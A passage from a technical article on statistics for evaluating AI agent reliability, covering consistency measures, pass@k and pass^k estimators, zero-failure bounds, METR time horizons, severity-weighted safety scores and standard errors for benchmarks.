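At p = 0.5 with five runs, the true score is 0 and the extra term is 4 × 0.25/5, or 0.2. Counting the possible results of five coin tosses gives the same value. All five agree in 2 of the 32 cases, which score 1. They split four to one in 10 cases, which score 0.36, and three to two in 20 cases, which score 0.04. The average over all 32 cases is 0.2.

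More erratic systems receive a larger bonus, so the bias narrows the gap between systems. Five runs would give system B an average score of 0.49 instead of 0.36, while A would stay at 1. When every task has K runs, an evaluator can remove the bias from the benchmark score with

corrected score = (K × observed score − 1)/(K − 1)

For B, this gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4 = 0.36.

Anyone reusing code for this score should check which formula it uses. The February 2026 preprint divided each task's variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of 0.25. With five runs, that ratio is 1.25 for every task with both successes and failures, so one success in five scored the same as three in five. A later version of the paper includes a note thanking readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

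### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that the results might only repeat what accuracy already shows, because p(1 − p) approaches 0 as p approaches 1. A developer who raises the success rate on every task from 80% to 99% cuts the within-task variance from 0.16 to about 0.01 without working on consistency itself. Wiedmann and colleagues similarly found that configurations with higher average scores varied less between runs, although their scores allowed partial credit.

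When a model repeats exactly the same pass/fail task, its success rate p determines the variance, the outcome consistency and the chance of any number of successes in a row. Measuring these separately adds no information beyond p.

Across many tasks, though, average accuracy does not determine how much the success rate varies from task to task, so each cell of the table gives figures for the two extremes. The first is for a system with the same success rate on every task, and the second is for a system that always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

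| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Five successes in five runs | Chance that a retry fails after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 1 | 3% to 50% | 50% to 100% |
| 80% | 0.36 to 1 | 33% to 80% | 20% to 100% |
| 95% | 0.81 to 1 | 77% to 95% | 5% to 100% |
| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 95% to 99% | 1% to 100% |

The objection gets stronger further down the second and third columns. A system with 99% accuracy can't have low outcome consistency, so a rise in consistency over several generations of models may mostly reflect rising accuracy. But the range in the last column hardly narrows. Two systems with 99% accuracy can still differ completely in whether a customer should retry a failed request.

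Real systems use this freedom. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Two of them had nearly the same accuracy:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Within-task variance | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Problems solved on all five runs | 36 | 43 |

Claude was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but there were seven more problems that it solved on every run. Pairs of Gemini runs disagreed about twice as often as pairs of Claude runs, so retries were more useful with Gemini. Based on these figures, another attempt after a failed run would succeed about 19% of the time with Gemini and 9% with Claude. The difference in intraclass correlation also appeared with a second, shorter prompt. This difference applies to the two services as tested, because Gemini had a higher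 limit on output length and the providers accepted different settings.

When systems differ in accuracy, evaluators can compare each system's result with the range of results possible at its accuracy. The intraclass correlation does this for variance, since it is 0 when all tasks have the same success rate and 1 when the system either always succeeds or always fails on each task. It is hard to estimate near 100% accuracy, where there may be only a few failures in a benchmark.

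### What an unchanged average can hide

Sediqin and colleagues give a worked example from their re-runs of Agents' Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all five repeats on 87 tasks. The scores allowed partial credit, and their variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. The intraclass correlation was therefore 0.143/0.183, or 0.78, which would count as good under the clinical thresholds.

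The pass counts look less reassuring. The agent passed 12 tasks on all five runs, never passed 63, and passed the remaining 12 in about two runs out of five. So of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it also failed half at least once. The many tasks it never passed help keep the intraclass correlation high, even though a user gains nothing from consistent failure.

The variation was also very uneven across tasks. The average within-task variance of 0.040 corresponds to a standard deviation (its square root) of 0.2. But the median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007, while tasks that moved between the benchmark's pass, partial credit and fail categories had a standard deviation of 0.350. The average describes hardly any individual task, so a list or chart of per-task results is worth publishing alongside it.

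Average scores barely reflected this variation. In a separate comparison of five models on 50 of the tasks, re-running changed each model's average score by 0.03 or less, but between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed category across five runs, depending on the model. For Claude, scores fell by an average of 0.31 on tasks recorded as passes that later changed category, and rose by an average of 0.47 on tasks recorded as failures that did so. The directions are expected because a recorded pass can only change category by getting worse, but the sizes show how large changes on individual tasks can cancel out in the average.

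The share of tasks on which Claude changed category differed between the two sets of runs. In the first set, it was 25% of 87 tasks. The second set used a random sample of 50 of those tasks, drawn to keep the mix of difficulty and recorded results, so about 13 should have changed category, but 23 did.

Sediqin and colleagues conclude that almost a quarter of the variation in recorded scores comes from which run was saved, not from the agent. That interpretation is sensible when ranking agents. But each customer gets only one run, so anyone about to use an agent should count this variation as part of its behavior.

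### Graded scores

When tasks are scored from 0 to 100, counting passes hides how much the scores vary between runs. The simplest measure of this variation is the standard deviation of repeated scores on each task. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming agents, calculates it from the share of software tests passed in each of five attempts, then averages it over tasks.

Two other measures are easier to explain to people without statistical training:

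percentile gap = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile

range = best score − worst score

Laban and Hayashi use the percentile gap, which covers the middle 80% of runs, to compare conversations. The range covers every run, and it grows with the number of runs because each additional run can widen it by setting a new best or worst score but can never narrow it.

The next table shows how much this affects the results when scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and software calculates the percentiles in the usual way, by interpolating between neighbouring scores.

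| Runs per task | Average range | Average percentile gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 |
| 20 | 37 | 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 |

The system is the same in every row. With more runs, the percentile gap settles at about 26, while the range keeps growing. If two identical systems were compared by range, one over five runs and the other over 20, the second would therefore look much less reliable. The percentile gap also depends on the number of runs, but less strongly. With ten runs, it is close to the gap between the second-best and second-worst scores.

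The percentile gap can miss rare, severe failures. A system that scores 90 on 95% of runs and 0 on the other 5% has a true percentile gap of 0. Its range is 90 if a bad run appears, but a set of ten runs has only a 40% chance of including one. Neither figure helps much here, so the evaluator should count the bad runs directly.

On pass/fail tasks, the percentile gap and the range are both too coarse to be useful. The true percentile gap is 1 for any success rate between 10% and 90%, so it is the same for a task with a 50% success rate as for one with an 85% rate. The range is 1 whenever a test includes at least one pass and one failure. For a task with a 90% success rate, that happens in 41% of tests with five runs and more than 99% of tests with 50 runs.

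### Action sequences

Two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different routes. To compare routes, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, and Rabanser and colleagues both use edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of actions into the other. For each pair of runs,

sequence similarity = 1 − edit distance/length of the longer list

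and the score for a task is the average over all pairs. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a similarity that ignores order. It compares how often each type of action appears in the two runs, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the similarity.

Take a refund agent that looks up the customer, checks the policy and then pays.

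| The other run | Similarity with order | Similarity without order |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up, pays, then checks the policy | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Looks up twice, checks the policy, then pays | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Only the measure that accounts for order detects the serious difference in the first row, where the agent pays before checking. It also takes a quarter off the score for a harmless repeated lookup. Neither measure distinguishes dangerous differences from harmless ones, so an evaluator who cares about a particular order, such as checking the policy before paying, should test for it separately.

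An agent can also use the same tools in two runs but give them different inputs. Yagubyan compares the inputs at each step by dividing the number of settings the two runs share by the number of distinct settings across both. If both runs book an economy seat on 20 May, but one adds three bags and the other two, they share two of four distinct settings and score 0.5. In 1,140 runs by six models, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for their inputs. Some input differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals.

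Agents tend to succeed more often when their sequences are similar across runs. Yagubyan found that 90% of runs were correct where sequence similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61% where it was lower. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every necessary tool. Task difficulty may explain some of the rest. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two different sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Among easy tasks, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. The same paper found that some agents repeatedly committed to a wrong answer, so similar sequences are at best a reason to expect success when no grader is available. Rabanser and colleagues point out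 that variety can help when an agent meets an obstacle and needs another approach.

### Variation in cost

An agent might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues take the costs of repeated runs and divide their standard deviation by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. They do the same for other resources, such as time and the number of tool calls, then average the results and convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

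resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

Suppose four runs cost $0.10 each and a fifth costs $0.60. The mean is $0.20 and the standard deviation, dividing by the five runs, is also $0.20. The coefficient of variation is therefore 1, and the score is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If every cost doubled, the score would stay the same, so it measures how predictable costs are regardless of their size.

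The Princeton researchers measure variation in cost over successful runs only, to keep it separate from failure. That makes sense for comparing agents but can mislead someone setting a budget, who also pays for failed runs. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying until it reaches its limit may produce the largest bills. For a budget, the mean and a high percentile of cost over all runs are more useful than the score.

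### Free text

Differences in wording are a poor guide to reliability. Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of agents' final messages matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. "You will get your money back within five days" and "Your refund should arrive in five days or less" share few words but make the same promise. Adding the single word "not" to "You are entitled to a refund" reverses the answer. Word overlap can therefore be low between answers that agree and high between answers that conflict.

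A better method is to decide in advance which facts or decisions matter to the user, extract them from each answer, and compare those. For the refund messages, these might be whether the customer will get a refund, how much, and when. A language model can do the extraction, but someone should check a sample by hand. The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different extracted results, so it can be calculated without knowing which result is correct. If an assistant says "Friday" on 60% of runs and "Monday" on 40%, two runs agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

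Labels also show disagreements that pass/fail grades miss. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question, and suggest that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem. But if all ten answers were wrong, all ten runs would have failed, giving an outcome consistency of 1 even though the advice conflicted.

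## Measuring how often a system fails

Anyone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how often it will fail and how much harm the failures will do, as well as how much its results vary.

### The formulas for pass@k and pass^k

If a task has success rate p, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all succeed with probability pᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

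Pass@k and pass^k both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless p is 0 or 1.

Milletarì and Kundu trace the standard estimate of pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in the original τ-bench paper in 2024 to test whether a customer-service agent would succeed every time it handled the same request.

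To estimate both measures from a limited number of runs, suppose a system succeeds on c of n runs of a task, and the evaluator picks k of those runs at random. The estimate of pass^k is the probability that all k are successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the probability that at least one is:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, or 0 if n < k. The formulas require at least k runs of each task. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value.

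### Why the shortcut overstates pass^k

Suppose a system succeeds on 16 of 20 runs, and k = 5. The 20 runs contain 15,504 different groups of five, and 4,368 of these contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 4,368/15,504, or 0.28. A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

The two calculations differ in whether the same run can be drawn more than once. If five runs are drawn without replacement, the probability of success is 16/20 on the first draw, 15/19 on the second if the first was a success, and so on down to 12/16 on the fifth. The shortcut uses 16/20 for every draw, as if the evaluator could draw the same successful run again and count it as new evidence.

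The shortcut of raising the measured success rate to the fifth power gives too high a figure on average, because overestimating the rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If a task's true success rate is 80%, the correct figure is 0.33. Two evaluations that measure 90% and 70% give 0.59 and 0.17, which average 0.38. Over many evaluations of this task, the shortcut gives an average of 0.37 with 20 runs per evaluation and 0.48 with five.

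The unbiased formula is better for benchmarks because random errors on individual tasks tend to cancel in the average, while the shortcut's upward bias remains. On a single task, the shortcut can still be closer to the truth. If the true success rate in the example is exactly 80%, the shortcut's 0.33 is correct and the unbiased estimate of 0.28 is too low.

For pass@k, the shortcut gives an estimate that is too low instead of too high. With four successes in 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 0.72, but the shortcut gives 0.67. Both errors shrink the gap between pass@k and pass^k, which makes an erratic system look more consistent than it is.

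### Calculating per task, then averaging

Evaluators should calculate both measures for each task before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu use an example in which a system succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its accuracy is 35%. Applying the formulas to that 35% gives very different results from applying them to each task:

| | Calculated per task, then averaged | Calculated from the accuracy of 35% |
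|---|---|---|
| Pass@5 | 75% | 88% |
| Pass^5 | 8.2% | 0.5% |

Calculating pass^5 from the overall accuracy gives a figure that is far too low, because nearly all the streaks of five successes come from the easier tasks. The shortcut's bias makes the estimate too high, but the two errors won't usually cancel.

Reporting both pass@k and pass^k can show whether an improvement in accuracy comes from greater capability or greater reliability. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. Accuracy rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business scenarios, and the estimates of pass^k also rose. But pass@5 showed no statistically significant change, and pass@20 was almost identical. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, and had added little to its capability.

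### Choosing k

The k in pass@k should be the number of attempts that somebody will make and check. If a programming tool gives up after three tries, its pass@100 is irrelevant to users. The k in pass^k should be the number of times the same task will come up during a period in which even one failure would be a serious problem. For an agent that prepares a company's payroll once a month, k is 12 if it has to go a year without a failure.

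Many evaluators use a small k because runs cost money. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, ran each of their 300 agent tasks three times and reported pass@3 and pass^3. With so few runs, pass^k barely distinguishes a good system from an excellent one:

| Success rate on the task | Pass^3 | Pass^10 | Pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

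Estimating pass^100 properly takes at least 100 runs of each task. Raising the success rate from fewer runs to the hundredth power isn't an adequate substitute, because a task with five successes in five runs would get a pass^100 of 100%.

Pass^k is less useful when each customer makes a different request and makes it only once, because accuracy alone then determines the expected number of failures.

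### What a test with no failures can rule out

If a system's true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability drops to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
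|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

At the 95% confidence level, 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A system with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. Supporting a success rate of 99.999%, the strictest threshold that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest for high-stakes autonomous work, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

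A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the fault, the evaluator has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The usual standard-error formula doesn't help when every run succeeds, because it gives an error of zero.

The bound also depends on which tasks make up the 300 runs. An evaluator could run three tasks 100 times each or 300 tasks once each. The first plan shows that the system is dependable on those three tasks, but gives little evidence about other tasks. If the system always fails on 10% of the requests that customers make, three randomly chosen tasks will miss the problem 73% of the time, however often the evaluator repeats them. Three hundred randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly reveal it. Neither plan can detect a failure that occurs only in conditions the test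 leaves out, such as a change to the booking system or a customer who writes in another language.

A grader that misses failures weakens the bound further. Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their fuller method detected from action records, server logs and the final state of the environment. If a judge catches 56% of violations, 300 runs with none detected rule out only violation rates above about 1.8%.

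### From failure rates to consequences

A failure rate of 1% over 10,000 uses means 100 failures on average. If the failures are independent, the total will fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, so a company can plan how many staff it needs to handle the failures.

Failures with a shared cause are harder to plan for. Suppose a company handles 100 requests a day for 100 days, and the only fault is a server problem that has a 1% chance each day of ruining all of that day's requests. The average is still 100 failures in 10,000 requests, but there is a 37% chance of no failures, and any failures come 100 at a time. An evaluator who makes 300 test runs in one afternoon has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

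Small failure rates also add up within a long job. If an agent has to complete 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, it finishes the job with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of jobs. To finish 99% of jobs, it would need to succeed on about 99.95% of steps.

This calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the job. An agent that notices and repairs four out of five mistakes has an effective failure rate of 0.2% per step and would finish 96% of jobs.

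Steps in the same job are rarely independent. An unclear instruction or a missing file can make several steps fail together, so for a given failure rate, more of the other jobs have no failures. If each step in a 20-step job has a 1% failure rate and failed steps are not repaired, the share of jobs that succeed could be anywhere from 80%, if no job has more than one failed step, to 99%, if the failed steps are all in the same 1% of jobs. Assuming independence gives 82%, close to the bottom of that range. A success rate measured on short, separate steps can also be too optimistic, because the agent has more to keep track of in a long job. Testing whole jobs avoids these assumptions, and the step results still help show where jobs go wrong.

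### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Estimates of how long a task a model can handle depend heavily on the required success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes such estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The horizon describes how difficult the task is for people, not how long the model spends working.

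*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, reports that METR's horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses a different method to estimate task length, puts the horizon of the leading models it tested at about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were further apart, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%.

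The newest time horizons are longer still. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's best-known chart uses the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs a task done dependably.

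A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, even when they are all as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task would have helped only with the mixed group.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A standard logistic curve through the two GPT-5 figures would put the model's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve where there is little data, but it shows how much shorter a model's horizon can be when users need near-certain success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*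 (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, argues that the whole curve of success against task length is a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

The estimates are uncertain, especially for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR's set then had few tasks that long. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a consistent error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every task time by the same factor would move the 50% and 80% horizons together, so it couldn't explain the gap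 between them.

Results also depend on the type of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. The comparison mixes projections with measurements made by different methods, so the exact ratios deserve less weight than the direction of the gap.

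### Weighing failures by the harm they do

Engineers commonly measure risk by multiplying how often a failure happens by how much harm it does. Rabanser and colleagues apply this to agents. A language model checks each run for broken rules and rates the worst violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

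Suppose two agents each organise files 1,000 times. One puts files in the wrong folder on 40 runs, a low-severity violation. The other permanently deletes important documents on 10 runs, a high-severity violation. The first scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 and the second 1 − 0.01 × 1, so both score 0.99, although few employers would consider them equally safe.

The scores match partly because the scale weights a high-severity failure only four times as heavily as a low-severity one. If a misplaced file costs $5 and a deletion costs $50,000, the first agent's failures cost an average of 20 cents per run and the second's cost $500. Real costs are better weights where somebody can estimate them, but an average can still mislead. A failure that costs $10 million once in a million runs has the same average cost as one that costs $10 every time, although only the first could bankrupt a small company.

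The most serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a test. An agent that gets through 300 runs without deleting anything could still have a deletion rate of up to about 1%. If each deletion costs $50,000, the average loss could be as much as $500 per run. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other measures would hide such risks.

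Ye and colleagues use a stricter rule within each task. They multiply the score for the work by a safety score, which drops to zero if the agent takes any forbidden action, so doing the rest of the task well can't make up for it. But the rule treats every forbidden action as equally bad, and its effect largely disappears when the scores are averaged. In a set of 300 tasks, one zero lowers the average by at most a third of a percentage point. Reporting a separate count for each level of severity, with its own upper bound, keeps serious failures visible.

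### Setting a pass mark

The acceptable failure rate depends partly on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. For example, a programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but an automated customer-service agent may send money by mistake before anyone can stop it.

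Reviewing an agent's work prevents only the failures that the reviewer catches. If an agent fails in 10% of 10,000 uses, it produces 1,000 failures. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten misses 100 of them, or 1% of all uses, and a reviewer who catches half misses 500. Plausible mistakes are harder to spot than obvious ones, so evaluators should test reviewers on the agent's actual failures. They should also time the reviews, because an agent saves little work if checking its answer takes as long as doing the task.

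An organisation can work out how much testing it needs from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle 10,000 refunds a month and will tolerate an average of one wrong payment a month. With no checks, the agent's rate of wrong payments must be at most 0.01%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test runs without a wrong payment. If a reviewer catches 95% of wrong payments before they go out, the limit rises to 0.2%, and about 1,500 such runs would be enough.

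## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

How much a system varies is separate from how precisely an evaluator has measured it, so even an erratic system can be measured precisely. The earlier comparison of 100 and 10,000 tasks showed this difference.

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the standard deviation the estimate would have over many repeats of the whole evaluation. With a large benchmark, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in about 95% of evaluations.

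### How tasks and runs reduce the error

Suppose an evaluator picks M tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one N times. On a single task, the observed success rate differs from the true rate p by a random error with variance p(1 − p)/N, because averaging N independent results divides their variance by N. The true rate also differs from task to task. The observed rate on a randomly chosen task therefore has a variance equal to the between-task variance plus the mean within-task variance divided by N. Averaging over M independent tasks divides that by M:

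variance of accuracy = (between-task variance + mean within-task variance/N)/M

The standard error of a mean score is the square root of its variance, which can be split into variance between tasks and variance between runs of the same task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this split to language models, and Milletarì and Kundu derived it for agents.

Adding tasks reduces both the between-task and within-task parts of the variance, but adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives a between-task variance of 1/12 and a mean within-task variance of 1/6. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the accuracy by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

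### Why extra runs don't count as extra tasks

A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat each one as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the average success rate was 48%. Pooling the 400 results gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct figure of 0.073. When they increased the runs to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although the evaluation still covered only 20 tasks.

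Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their published advice. They give a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, although a later formula in the same paper separates the two variances correctly. For GPT-5 on the hardest level of GAIA, with 26 questions and 64 runs of each, the earlier formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while the correct one gives about 7.8.

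### How to spend 1,000 runs

For example, an evaluator might be able to do at most 1,000 runs of a system with a between-task variance of 0.08 and a mean within-task variance of 0.12. Together, these variances correspond to an accuracy of about 72%.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.030 |
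| 10 | 100 | 0.090 |

Mustahsan and colleagues prove that the best way to measure accuracy with a fixed number of runs is to use a new task for each run, until the benchmark has none left. But running 1,000 tasks once each gives no information about reliability. Running 100 tasks ten times each doubles the error in the accuracy estimate, but makes it possible to estimate the within-task variance and pass^k for any k up to 10.

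Two runs per task are enough to measure average disagreement. In this example, 24% of pairs of runs should disagree, and 500 pairs would measure that share with a standard error of about two points. But two runs can't show which tasks are unreliable. A model with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed in both runs 81% of the time, so it will usually look perfectly reliable on that task. Ten runs would show at least one failure 65% of the time.

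The case for one run per task also assumes that new tasks cost nothing. Somebody who has to write the tasks and check the answer keys should run each one more often. For a fixed total cost, the most precise estimate of accuracy comes from

N = √[(within-task variance/between-task variance) × (cost of a task/cost of a run)]

If a task costs $200 to write and a run costs $2, the example gives N = √(1.5 × 100), or about 12 runs per task.

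### This benchmark or tasks in general

The standard errors in the table apply to the whole pool of tasks from which the evaluator drew the benchmark. An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can leave out the between-task variance, because those tasks are fixed. For 100 tasks run ten times each, the standard error is then √(0.12/1,000), or 0.011, instead of 0.030.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. A company testing an agent on the 40 kinds of request it receives is in a similar position. Someone who reads a leaderboard to choose a model for other work needs the larger error, which includes the variation from the choice of questions.

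Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but it may not be better on the next 100, because the number a model gets right typically varies by about five from one set to another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and uses statistical models that also estimate how hard each question is.

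Neither error accounts for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the user's. Adding tasks also does not reduce the part of the error that arises when a language model does the grading and favours one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this part falls only when the evaluator adds judges.

### When tasks are related

The formula assumes independent tasks, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one sample of problems to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true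 score only about half the time.

If every group has V tasks and ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated the correlation ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so with ten problems per template the standard error should be about 2.8 times as large as the ordinary formula suggests. The correlation was only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 Python projects. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

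### Errors for pass^k

The standard error of pass^k is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimates for the M tasks, divided by √M. It covers variance between tasks and between runs, because each task's estimate already contains the run-to-run noise.

When k equals the number of runs, each task's estimate is either 1 or 0, and the standard error is √[q(1 − q)/M], where q is the share of tasks the model completed on every run. Gupta, Bhatia and Li tested a document-search assistant that found the right page on all ten runs for 50.9% of 739 questions. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points if the questions are independent.

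For a single task with success rate p and n runs, Milletarì and Kundu give an exact variance:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The estimate averages over every possible group of k runs, and these groups overlap. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs. Two such groups together contain 2k − r different runs, which all succeed with probability p^(2k − r).

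If a model succeeds on a task 80% of the time, its true pass^5 is 0.33. An estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of 0.19, so it is very imprecise for a single task. Averaging the estimates over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error to 0.019.

### Results of 0% or 100%

The usual formula, √[p̂(1 − p̂)/M], gives a misleading standard error of zero when a system solves every task or none. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this problem on a benchmark of 20 questions about using tools. In their simulations, ordinary confidence intervals were also too narrow in less extreme cases. With 100 tasks, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

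They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2M) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/M + z²/(4M²))]/(1 + z²/M)

For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and gives almost the same range here.

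Both intervals need one independent result per task. An evaluator who ran 20 tasks 20 times each can enter the number of tasks the model completed on every run, with M = 20, but can't count the 400 runs as independent results.

### Comparing two systems task by task

When two systems attempt the same tasks, both tend to fail the hard ones. Subtracting one system's success rate from the other's on each task removes much of this shared difficulty. The standard error of the average gap is the standard deviation of the M differences divided by √M. Its square is, on average,

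(variance of the true gap across tasks + within-task variance of A/N + within-task variance of B/N)/M

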